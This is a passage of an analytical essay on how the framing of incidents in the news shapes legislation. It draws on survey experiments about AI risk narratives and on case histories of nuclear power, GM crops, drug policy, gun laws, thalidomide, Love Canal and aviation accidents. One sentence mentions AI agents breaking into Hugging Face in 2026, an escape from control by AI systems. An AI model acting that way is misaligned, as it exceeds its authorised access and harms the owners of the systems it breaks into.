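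Competition weakens a frame because an opposing frame brings back the considerations that the first one left out. People can then weigh the two against each other and against what they already believed. Tversky and Kahneman found something similar with bets. When they presented two decisions separately, only 3% of people chose the pair of options that was better overall. When they showed another group the totals for each pair, all 86 people chose the better one.

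In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to competing frames, in experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and competition altered the effects of framing without eliminating them. So a weak argument doesn't cancel a strong one just by appearing beside it. If readers find "AI intruder" more convincing than "badly chosen training rewards", balanced coverage could still leave most of them thinking about intruders.

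The timing of competing messages also matters. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed, but people who had thought hard about the first message held on to it. McGinty and colleagues could not observe any of this, since most participants finished the whole exercise, including the reading, in under four minutes.

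Experiments that show people a single frame may be fairly realistic for the first days after an AI incident, when the developer is often the only party that knows what happened. Experiments with competing frames are more like the months in which a committee works on a bill, after victims, rival companies and outside researchers have given their own versions. If so, the first headline has its greatest effect on opinion before there is a bill to vote on. It could still matter by affecting which committee handles the issue, but a public survey would not detect that.

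### Experiments on AI

Some critics of AI warn that advanced systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Others reply that such talk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the largest experimental study of how people react to different stories about AI. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

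Participants saw five headlines with opening lines, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks or all about its benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

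Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect in the third study was 0.31, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. These effects are small for five alarming headlines. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one study, people who had seen them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result, but the next study found no drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

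Hoes and Gilardi present this as evidence against the distraction hypothesis, and it is good evidence about public worry. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature's agenda has much less room, so stories about extinction could still crowd out a bill on biased hiring software even if no voter cared less about bias. The second study included questions about support for AI governance, but the main article reports only how people saw the risks.

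Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who were interested in mobilising the public, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see themselves in the story. They write that concern rises with messages about nearer harms: lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that the results support this view. The team works at advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a practical reason to get the answer right but also a stake in a particular kind of campaign. Their conclusion does fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people rate nearby harms as more likely.

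Both tests took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Until then, stories about AI escaping control were mostly predictions, so participants had good reason to treat them as less urgent than biased algorithms. A story about an actual escape with a named victim might have more effect than any headline from 2024.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured what the public wants from AI regulation without varying the news people read. It used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and stronger for military AI. People who saw AI as a high risk, and people who knew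 more about it, supported regulation more.

The difference in responses on military and workplace AI suggests that how an event is categorized could change the kind of rule people want. People might think of a treaty if reporters describe an incident as a national security threat, but of a labour inspector if they describe the same incident as a workplace failure. This evidence is indirect, because respondents judged whole areas of use rather than two descriptions of one event.

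*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, also found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought the EU's existing regulation was adequate. Someone who reads a frightening story but assumes the law already covers it may not want a new rule. The same analysis linked whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity to how useful they found it and how much they used it. A week of headlines is unlikely to change AI's usefulness to them or their use of it much.

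No experiment seems to have described one AI incident to some people as a security breach, to others as an alignment failure and to others as company misconduct, and then asked whom they blame and which rules they want. The closest evidence supports only a guess about the results. Since safety rules for AI are already popular, the different descriptions would probably change overall support for regulation very little, much as the "dangerous people" paragraph did little for background checks. They would probably have more effect on blame and on support for less familiar measures, such as government tests before a model's release. Still, people who read the breach version might want breach notification rules without wanting release tests any less. Because a government with limited time has to choose among measures, participants would need to rank them or divide a fixed budget among them, rather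 than approve every measure on a list.

### From a survey answer to a statute

News can affect policy by changing what policymakers think directly, or by changing what the public thinks and so putting pressure on policymakers, according to *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage about extreme risk protection order*, a study of the American press and gun policy. The experiments in this section cover only the effect of news on public opinion.

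The gun experiment shows how much can happen between public opinion and law. Congress had already passed a law on the more popular policy in 2008, after the Virginia Tech shooting, when it gave states money to report certain people with a history of mental illness to the background-check system. Attempts to ban large-capacity magazines had failed. This outcome fits a government that follows public opinion, since 71% supported the first policy and 48% the second, but it also fits one that follows organised interests. As Lombrozo noted, the National Rifle Association preferred to talk about dangerous people and wanted a national database to track them. Because both the majority and the gun lobby supported the law that passed, we can't use it to separate the two explanations. Even if every American had read the "dangerous guns" story and support for the magazine ban had reached 69%, the ban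 would still have faced the same lobby.

Legislators also hear about events from staff, lobbyists and agencies, which should expose them to more competing accounts than survey participants get and weaken the effect of any single one. But expertise may not protect them from the effects of wording, since physicians split over the two versions of the disease problem much as the students did. We cannot learn from experiments on the general public whether the competing accounts or the wording matters more.

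People can say in a survey that they want safety before innovation, or government oversight instead of self-regulation, but hardly anyone has a view on whether companies should have to report "unauthorised access" or "a model acting outside its instructions". There may be no public opinion for a headline to shift on such details, and the wording is left to whoever takes part when officials write the definitions.

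## How did the description of a problem shape environmental and health law?

Surveys provide little evidence of where a statute's wording comes from, so the history of laws is more useful. Researchers have studied nuclear power, genetically modified crops, illegal drugs and mass shootings long enough to compare people's descriptions of each problem to the rules governments adopted. The order of events is usually clear, but the causes are harder to establish. Only the research on mass shootings comes close to the random assignment of an experiment.

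### How the nuclear industry lost control

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected reactors to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain how an industry with billions of dollars and many allies in government could lose an argument so completely.

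Baumgartner and Jones's main idea is the policy image, the mix of facts and emotional tone in how people understand and discuss a policy. Unlike a frame, which describes an event, a policy image covers a whole issue and can last for decades. Nuclear power always had at least two images, one of progress and one of danger, but Baumgartner and Jones argue that public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

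A policy image affects law by way of the policy venue, roughly as follows:

1. While a technology has a good image, the government hands it to people who want it to succeed, and few outsiders take an interest.
2. Critics who get nowhere with those people take the problem to another venue, such as a court, a state government or a different committee, where a darker image gets a better hearing.
3. The new venue holds hearings and makes rulings, which generate news and attract more critics. The image gets worse, and still more venues open up.

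*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) identifies the closed group in this case as the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They treated reactor safety as a technical matter for experts. Their opponents described the arrangement as a problem of power. One Californian campaigner called it "the tyranny of scientific priesthood" and wanted democratic control of technology.

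The group that controlled nuclear power policy broke up in the 1970s. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case, about a plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write its own environmental impact statements and could not limit them to radiation. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. A month after the ruling, President Nixon put an economist, James Schlesinger, in charge of the commission, and Schlesinger told an industry audience not to expect the agency to fight the industry's battles. Long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from overheating in an accident, then damaged the commission's credibility because critics accused it of intimidating staff who had doubts. Congress moved the commission's safety work to a new agency, which opened in 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic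 Energy, and its work went to committees less friendly to the industry.

Baumgartner and Jones called this kind of change "subsystem collapse". A passage from their 1991 article, reproduced in *Subsystem collapse*, defines it as a change in organisation that lets interests with little sympathy for the industry intrude in critical ways. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, which many people remember as the turning point, happened after all of this, in March 1979.

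The researchers measured the image by coding the titles of articles in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, according to whether an industry official would be pleased to see them. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, describes how the project combined the index with records of congressional hearings to follow public and official attention across nine issues. Baumgartner and Jones also collected regulatory data, share prices and "reality checks", their term for figures on the underlying problem. Their analysis, which they describe as simple, consists largely of trend lines over several decades. These can show that critical coverage, hostile hearings and stricter regulation arrived together, and sometimes which came first, but they can't rule out a common cause such as the environmental movement, which changed how Americans saw rivers, pesticides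 and car exhausts as well as reactors.

Benson's figures on licensing show the change in regulation more directly, and also why the cause is hard to isolate.

| | Average review time, decided before the Calvert Cliffs ruling | Average review time, pending at the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to build a reactor | 14 months | 40 months |
| Licence to operate one | 21 months | 46 months |

Reviews of building permits had already been growing longer in the late 1960s, so the apparently large effect of the new venue may partly reflect that earlier trend. The court was also applying a general environmental statute that Congress had not written with reactors in mind, so part of the venue change had nothing to do with the image of nuclear power. Benson found that a one-standard-deviation increase in state intervention in a licensing case was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating licence,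 and that liberal states became more likely to intervene in the 1970s. He says the study does not establish cause.

An earlier study, by Cohen in 1979, gives the image a smaller role. Cohen compared reactors whose applications were under review in the same year, which removes the general trend, and coded the objections raised by the public. Objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with 11 more months of review, while procedural objections made no significant difference. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about safety. On that reading, the critics' description of nuclear power caught on partly because the agency's engineers privately agreed with some of it.

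Economics is the main rival explanation for the industry's decline. Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, concludes that it was not, and points out that the industry faced major challenges before the accident. A paper from Ifri, a French research institute, attributes the halt in American construction to both basic economics and political obstacles, and notes that many other countries paused too. But cost and regulation are hard to separate. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that American costs rose because of policy choices, since some other countries avoided the increase. If that is right, some of the economic causes of the decline were themselves political.

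Political party does not explain much here, since a Republican president appointed the chairman who distanced the commission from the industry. Organised interests explain more, although the richest ones lost. State politicians built careers on opposing local plants, and consumer advocates attacked the utilities' economics. Benson cites research attributing the difference between American and Japanese nuclear policy to the number of points in the American system where an opponent can block a decision. A bad image probably does less damage where critics have few ways to block decisions. France, for example, went on building reactors after Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), which applies Baumgartner and Jones's model to Britain, finds some support for it and some weaknesses.

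The stricter rules may well have helped. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer to review had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety incidents a month once it was running, after allowing for its age and design. This is also a correlation, and the incidents were minor.

### Judging the plant or the technique

The United States and the European Union considered nearly the same genetically modified crops at nearly the same time and wrote different laws. American officials described the crops as new varieties of familiar plants, while European officials described them as the output of a new and uncertain technique. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, described this as a contrast between product and process, first in a 1995 essay and then in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain, Germany and the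 European Union.

The Reagan administration set out American policy on genetic engineering in the 1986 Coordinated Framework. Its premise was that the technology posed no special kind of risk, so no new statute was necessary. The Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA would use their existing powers. Biotechnology companies supported the approach, and the National Academy of Sciences gave it scientific backing. In 1992 the FDA said it would generally treat food from engineered plants like any other food, and invited companies to consult it voluntarily.

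The European Community passed a directive on the release of genetically modified organisms in 1990. The Commission's environment directorate led the work, and environmental ministries in the member states gained much of the authority. The directive required an assessment and a permit based on how an organism had been made. Later rules added approval for food and feed, mandatory labels, and records that let officials trace a product back through the supply chain.

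Breeders can produce a crop that tolerates a weedkiller by exposing seeds to a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the plants that survive spraying. Engineers can produce one by inserting a gene. A farmer would use both plants in the same way, but European law requires a permit only for the one with the inserted gene. It exempts the other because breeders had used chemical mutation for decades. Canada's regulators look for novel traits, so they can examine both.

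American practice did not fully follow the principle of regulating products rather than processes. For years the Department of Agriculture's rules applied mainly when a developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium that engineers commonly use to carry genes into plants, so they depended on the method. A government can tell the public that it regulates products while relying on a legal trigger that concerns the process, so a researcher has to read the rules as well as the public statements.

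News coverage does not explain Europe's original choice well, because the directive dates from 1990 and the main wave of hostile European coverage came in the second half of the decade, after the first large shipments of modified soybeans arrived in 1996. That same year the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, which damaged trust in officials who vouched for food. The coverage fits Europe's later tightening much better. European governments approved no new modified crops from the late 1990s until 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found the delays unlawful after a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina. In the United States, Matthew Nisbet and Bruce Lewenstein examined elite newspapers and magazines from 1970 to 1999 and found that most coverage of biotechnology stressed scientific progress and economic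 prospects. That matches the American rules, but newspapers often relied on the same officials and scientists who shaped those rules.

Economic interests divided along similar lines. America had large biotechnology companies and farmers who exported maize and soybeans, while European farmers had less to gain and European supermarkets could easily promise food without modified ingredients. An American administration that disliked new regulation had an obvious reason to prefer the description that required none. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) attributes transatlantic differences in regulation to public pressure, the preferences of influential officials and the criteria they use to assess risk. These explanations overlap with framing, because choosing the criteria also means choosing how to describe the problem.

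Jasanoff interprets laws, policy documents, interviews and institutional history from a handful of countries, so this evidence can't isolate one cause. But the underlying technology was the same in every country, which makes it hard to claim that the facts alone dictated the law.

The definitions lawmakers chose outlasted the arguments behind them. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the 1990s definitions covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which nobody had in mind when the directive passed. Plants made with the older methods of chemical and radiation mutation stayed exempt. Legislators face a similar choice with AI. A rule can cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or every system that can do a particular dangerous thing. Either definition may later cover models that its drafters never considered.

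### Crack and opioids

Baumgartner and Jones distinguish drug abuse from nuclear power because drug abuse has no politically legitimate defenders. The political fight is therefore over the remedy, which can be education, treatment or prison.

In 1986 the basketball star Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose, and a national panic about drugs followed, much of it about crack, a smokable form of the drug. But Bias had taken powder cocaine, according to the R Street Institute's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*. Congress quickly passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, which imposed severe mandatory minimum sentences on people who sold crack (Larkin 2014). In setting the weights that triggered these sentences, the law treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder, until Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010 (The New Republic 2022). The law gave prosecutors more authority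 and took away much of judges' discretion over sentences.

Officials did much to promote the description of drug use as a crime. *Treatment Versus Punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021) cites research by Katherine Beckett showing that public concern about drugs followed what government officials were saying rather than how many people used drugs. Both parties largely accepted this description. The Republican platform of 1992 demanded punishment for drug users, including prison. By 2016 the party's platform lamented the opioid crisis and called for agreement on a bill to expand prevention and promote treatment, which President Obama then signed.

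Kim and colleagues also collected figures that show how little attention depended on the number of deaths.

| | Crack years | Opioid years |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times front-page stories that mention the drug | 417 (1989–1990) | 68 (2017–2018) |
| Americans who called drugs the country's most important problem | 64% (1989) | 2% (2018) |

Opioids killed about 2 in every 100,000 Americans in 1995 and 13 in 2016. By then they were killing far more people each year than all drugs combined had at the height of the crack scare.

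Reporters are usually said to have treated crack use as a crime and opioid use as an illness, and Congress to have done the same. Shachar, Wise and Katznelson (2020), in *Criminal Justice or Public Health*, compared the wording of a national sample of newspaper articles from 1988–89 and 2016–17. Articles on opioids tended to use medical terms, while articles on crack tended to use criminal justice terms. Lindsay and Vuolo (2021) read 400 articles in the New York Times and Washington Post and found that the coverage humanised white people who used opiates and vilified Black people who used crack.

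However, reporters often described opioid abuse as a crime rather than an illness. *Criminal Activity or Treatable Health Condition?* (2015), led by Emma McGinty, who also led the experiment on shooting stories, examined 673 newspaper and television stories on prescription opioids from 1998 to 2012. Among stories that named a cause, 57% mentioned illegal dealing. Only 8% mentioned drug companies' failure to disclose the risks, although experts agree that this failure contributed significantly to the epidemic. Among stories that named a solution, 64% mentioned law enforcement and 3% mentioned more treatment. Two thirds of the individual drug users described were involved in illegal activity. Between the first three years and the last three, the share of stories naming a solution that mentioned prevention rose from 10% to 55%, while the share that mentioned law enforcement fell from 70% to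 57%.

Within about a decade, the press went from describing opioids mostly as a criminal problem to describing them mostly as a medical one, though the drugs and many of the users were the same. This weakens the idea that opioids got gentle treatment from the press simply because of who used them, though users' race may have helped to speed the change. The framing of opioids as a problem of company conduct also did well in litigation, which coverage before 2012 gave little hint of. States, cities and counties sued opioid makers and distributors, and the settlements came to more than $50 billion.

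Kim and colleagues coded every House bill on illegal drugs from 1983 to 2016 as punishing drug use, promoting treatment or prevention, both, or neither. In 1989, 30 members introduced a punitive bill. Treatment bills did not overtake punitive ones until the mid-2010s, about when press coverage began treating drug use as a medical problem. But the opioid articles that Shachar and colleagues studied date from 2016 and 2017, too late to show that coverage changed before Congress did. The press and Congress may both have followed the same doctors, officials and bereaved families.

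The measure also leaves out bills that specifically targeted dealers, because Kim and colleagues wanted to know how Congress treated users. Crack's most notorious penalties fell on dealers, and so do most of the penalties for fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many recent deaths. In 2025 Congress passed a law that put fentanyl-related substances permanently in the most restricted legal category. Congress can treat people who use a drug more gently while treating people who sell it more harshly, and a count of bills about users will show only the gentler treatment.

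The study's most relevant evidence on the rival explanations links bills to deaths in each member's district and compares each member with the same member in other years. Members became more likely to sponsor a treatment bill the year after opioid deaths or deaths among white people rose, but not after cocaine deaths or deaths among Black people rose. A two-standard-deviation rise in white deaths was associated with a 1.3-point increase in the chance that a member would sponsor a treatment bill, roughly doubling the usual rate of 1.1%. Sponsorship of punitive bills was unrelated to local deaths. The results were less clear for cosponsorship, which takes less effort, and members also cosponsored more punitive bills when opioid deaths rose.

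Race therefore looks like a strong alternative explanation to framing, and party a weak one, since Democrats and Republicans responded alike. Kim and colleagues also tested local news, using Snyder and Strömberg's measure of how well a district matches its newspaper or television market. They found little evidence that local coverage changed how members responded to deaths, but they did not test the national coverage that described crack as a crime wave. They suggest that members who sponsored punitive bills may have been responding to the media or to public opinion. All of these results are correlations. The analyses control for many factors, including homicide rates, but the deaths were not randomly assigned, and sponsoring a bill does not mean it will pass.

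Survey experiments offer causal evidence, though only about the public's views. For *The Political Effects of Opioid Addiction Frames*, Raychaudhuri, Mendelberg and McDonough wrote realistic news stories that varied the race of the drug user and how sympathetic the story was. In an interview published as the Niskanen Center's *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy*, Raychaudhuri said that sympathetic stories raised white Americans' support for treatment, and raised it more when the user was white. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Michael Hankinson found that the race of opioid users in the news can affect whether people favour treatment or punishment. Race is part of the framing here, because reporters describe a problem partly through the people they choose to portray.

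### One kind of event, opposite laws

A mass shooting is more like an AI incident than a drug epidemic is, because it is sudden and everyone learns of it at once. It is also much easier to study than a slow change in a policy image, because politicians and campaigners cannot choose when it happens. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings are largely random once you allow for population. A researcher can therefore compare places that had a shooting with places that did not and treat much of the difference as the shooting's effect.

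Supporters of gun control attribute a shooting to the killer's easy access to a powerful weapon, so they propose restricting weapons or buyers. The National Rifle Association and its allies say the victims were defenceless, so they propose letting more people carry guns. Both sides agree on who fired, who died and the need for a response, which in the United States usually falls to state legislatures.

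Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin measured that response in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and over 3,000 enacted laws from every state between 1989 and 2014, and classified the laws by whether they tightened or loosened restrictions. They compared each state with itself in other years, accounting for nationwide changes.

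In the year after a single mass shooting, the state where it happened saw about 15% more firearm bills as a result. Mass shootings account for well under 1% of American gun deaths, but each death in one had dozens of times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide. This is the clearest evidence in the four cases that a focusing event puts a problem on the agenda, and the effect has little to do with how much harm guns do overall.

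Public debate after a shooting is mostly about gun control, but the clearest measured effect on enacted laws was to loosen restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in enacted laws where Democrats were in control, and no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

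State responses to the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut show the same split at a national scale. The next spring, Connecticut's Democratic legislature banned the sale of magazines that hold more than ten rounds and extended its ban on certain rifles, while South Dakota's Republican legislature let school boards arm teachers and volunteers. Legislators in both states had seen the same national news, in which the share of stories that blamed lawmakers had doubled. The shooting happened in Connecticut, and its legislators faced pressures that South Dakota's did not, but the same news had plainly not led both states to the same remedy.

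Party is therefore the best supported of the rival explanations for gun laws, and it explains them better than any simple version of the framing theory. The timing of shootings is close to random, so the rise in bills is probably a real effect. The evidence on party control is weaker because Republican states tend to have more gun owners, larger rural populations, stronger gun organisations and different laws to begin with, and any of these might produce the loosening. Comparing states where one party barely won the legislature with states where it barely lost would separate the effect of party from these other factors, although the number of mass shootings in such states is small. The study does not test race.

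Voters' views do not seem to explain the laws either. Yousaf found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties that had a mass shooting, and found similar results when comparing successful shootings with failed ones. Shootings also widened the divide between the parties over gun policy. Republican legislators who loosened gun laws may have been following their primary voters, but they were not following the voters nearest the shootings.

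News coverage may still matter. Luca and colleagues found that the number of bills increased more after shootings that got more coverage. Coverage might put pressure on legislators, but deadlier and more shocking attacks get more coverage and would probably lead to more bills anyway. A study could separate these effects by using unrelated events that affect coverage, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with the Olympics. It would help explain how many bills legislators write, but not whether those bills tighten or loosen gun laws.

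Advocates' preparation may better explain the direction that new laws take. In comments to UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected gun control advocates to be well informed and have specific policies ready after each new shooting, which earlier campaigns had lacked. Their opponents were organising too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. These groups did not need newspapers to interpret a shooting for them, because they had already decided what caused it and what should be done.

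## Do laws passed after accidents address what caused them?

It is hard to show that a law passed after a shooting missed the cause, because people who disagree about guns rarely agree on what the cause was. Laws passed after accidents with medicines, ships and aircraft are easier to judge, since investigators usually publish a finding on the cause and anyone can compare the law with it.

Three questions help to identify a misdirected rule, and they work for AI rules as well:

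1. Would the rule have applied to the event?
2. Would it have prevented the event or reduced the harm?
3. Does it reach the main cause that investigators later found?

The test assumes that the rule was in force well before the event and people obeyed it. It works better on single provisions than on whole laws, since one act can contain both a provision that would have saved everyone and one unrelated to the event.

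Deciding what the main cause was takes the most judgement, because investigators usually list several. A rule can also do a lot of good without addressing the main cause. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American road safety changed in the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people a year were dying in car accidents. Officials had concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads, driver education and traffic law. They then accepted that some collisions would happen anyway, and expected manufacturers to protect the people inside with seat belts and airbags. A seat-belt law would not address the main cause of a crash caused by a drunk driver, but it would still save lives.

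### A safety disaster and a law about whether drugs work

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in an estimated 10,000 or more children before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The American licensee still gave doctors about 2.5 million tablets for what it called trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American children.

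In July 1962, a Washington Post story about Kelsey made the near miss famous, and President Kennedy signed amendments to American drug law in October. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug prices, monopoly, advertising and whether medicines worked. The hearings had led to hostile headlines about the industry, but Congress would almost certainly not have acted without thalidomide.

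The best-known of the 1962 amendments requires companies to prove that a new drug works. Thalidomide would probably have passed, because it did help people sleep. The requirement did not address the main cause of the disaster, which was that nobody had properly checked whether the drug could harm a foetus. Other provisions came much closer to addressing this. They gave the FDA more control over drug trials, generally required researchers to get patients' consent, and stopped new drugs from going on sale just because the agency had failed to object in time.

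In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that requiring proof of efficacy cost patients more than it saved them. American companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman found little evidence that the requirement had mainly kept ineffective drugs off the market. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, where the American requirement did not apply, so the requirement probably does not explain the whole drop.

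Daniel Carpenter defended the FDA in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He found that before 1962 its reviewers were already asking whether drugs worked, since they couldn't judge whether a risk was acceptable without knowing the benefit. If so, 1962 is a poor dividing line for Peltzman's comparison. Carpenter also argues that doctors and patients take up new medicines more readily when they trust that a regulator has removed the bad ones.

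*Peltzman Revisited* updates the critique with the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, and estimates that its net benefits were unprecedented. That is good evidence that delaying approval does serious harm, but weaker evidence against requiring proof of efficacy, because the vaccines went through large trials that tested their efficacy.

### Love Canal and the spread of alarm

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. It then sold the site to the local school board for a dollar, and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, local papers reported burnt children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours, and in August 1978 both the state and President Carter declared an emergency. In December 1980 Congress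 passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up old waste sites and makes polluters liable for the cost, even if their dumping was legal at the time.

Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how alarm about a danger spreads, with Love Canal as its main example. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Those who know little about a danger take other people's alarm as evidence, while those with doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Each person who speaks up makes the danger easier to bring to mind, which convinces more people. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

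Superfund passes the three-part test fairly easily. It would have applied to Love Canal, it could have paid for an earlier clean-up, and its liability rules cover a company that buries waste and then sells the land. Kuran and Sunstein object that there was little harm to prevent. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. A study that made the front page of the New York Times had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, but it turned out to be flawed. However, a 2011 study of births to former residents found more premature births before the evacuation than in the rest of upstate New York, although the numbers were small.

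In *Unfinished Business* (1987), the Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' ranking of environmental risks with the public's. Americans put hazardous waste sites first, ahead of pesticides, indoor air pollution and thinning of the ozone layer. The experts rated the sites a medium or low risk and ranked indoor air pollution much higher. People also care about who imposed a risk on them and whether they agreed to it, so this gap doesn't prove the public wrong. But people can be insensitive to the size of a frightening risk. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people who read a vivid account of cancer from arsenic in water were willing to pay about the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger.

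Kuran and Sunstein's article also describes a much clearer case of a misdirected rule. In 1996 TWA flight 800 crashed off New York, killing all 230 people on board, and many people suspected a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed extensive new defences against terrorism within 45 days, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault, which no airport search would have found. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not issue its main rule on making fuel tanks less flammable until 2008.

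### Two experienced pilots and a rule about experience

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. News coverage focused on the pilots' low pay, long commutes and experience, and relatives of the victims lobbied for stricter qualifications. In August 2010, Congress required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 flight hours. First officers had previously needed 250, according to AIN's *1,500-hour Pilot Rule Presents Challenges And Opportunities* (2013).

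The pilots' hours appear in the accident report, NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010).

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours when Colgan hired them | 618 | 1,470 |
| Flight hours at the time of the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Certificate | Airline transport pilot | Commercial pilot |

Both pilots had well over 1,500 hours on the night of the crash. The first officer would have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, but she already had enough hours to apply for one. The 1,500-hour rule would have made more difference when Colgan hired them, because the captain would have needed almost 900 more hours and the first officer 30. So defenders of the rule have to argue that the extra hours before 2005 would have changed what the captain did in 2009.

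As the aircraft slowed on its approach, the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The correct response is to lower the nose and add power. The captain added some power but pulled the column back, and the aircraft stalled. The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause and listed several contributing failures, including that neither pilot was watching the airspeed. The captain had also failed four official flight tests, and told Colgan about only one of the three he had failed before applying for the job. Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* adds that neither pilot had adequate training for an unexpected stall, and that the airline should have picked out the captain for remedial training.

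The cockpit recording helps explain why the accident looked like a problem of inexperience. Minutes before the crash, the first officer said that she had "never seen icing conditions" before joining Colgan and that she had built up 1,600 hours flying around Phoenix, Arizona. A rule that counts hours would have had her fly more of them in the same desert conditions.

In *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the FAA estimated that the certificate requirement Congress had imposed would cost $6.4 billion, and it listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The agency reduced that cost by about $2.3 billion by giving credit for military service and aviation degrees. It also added a training course and a requirement to qualify on the specific type of aircraft, which together would cost $313 million and bring safety benefits worth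 $577 million.

A separate rule came much closer to addressing the cause. FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and monitor the aircraft, and to give remedial training to those who need it. It would have applied to both Colgan pilots and might well have saved them. The FAA had proposed an early version in January 2009, a month before the crash.

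Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule point out that no American passenger airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington. But airlines also changed their stall training, rest schedules and checks on pilots' records during those years, so we cannot tell from the safety record which change helped.

### A drunk captain and a second hull

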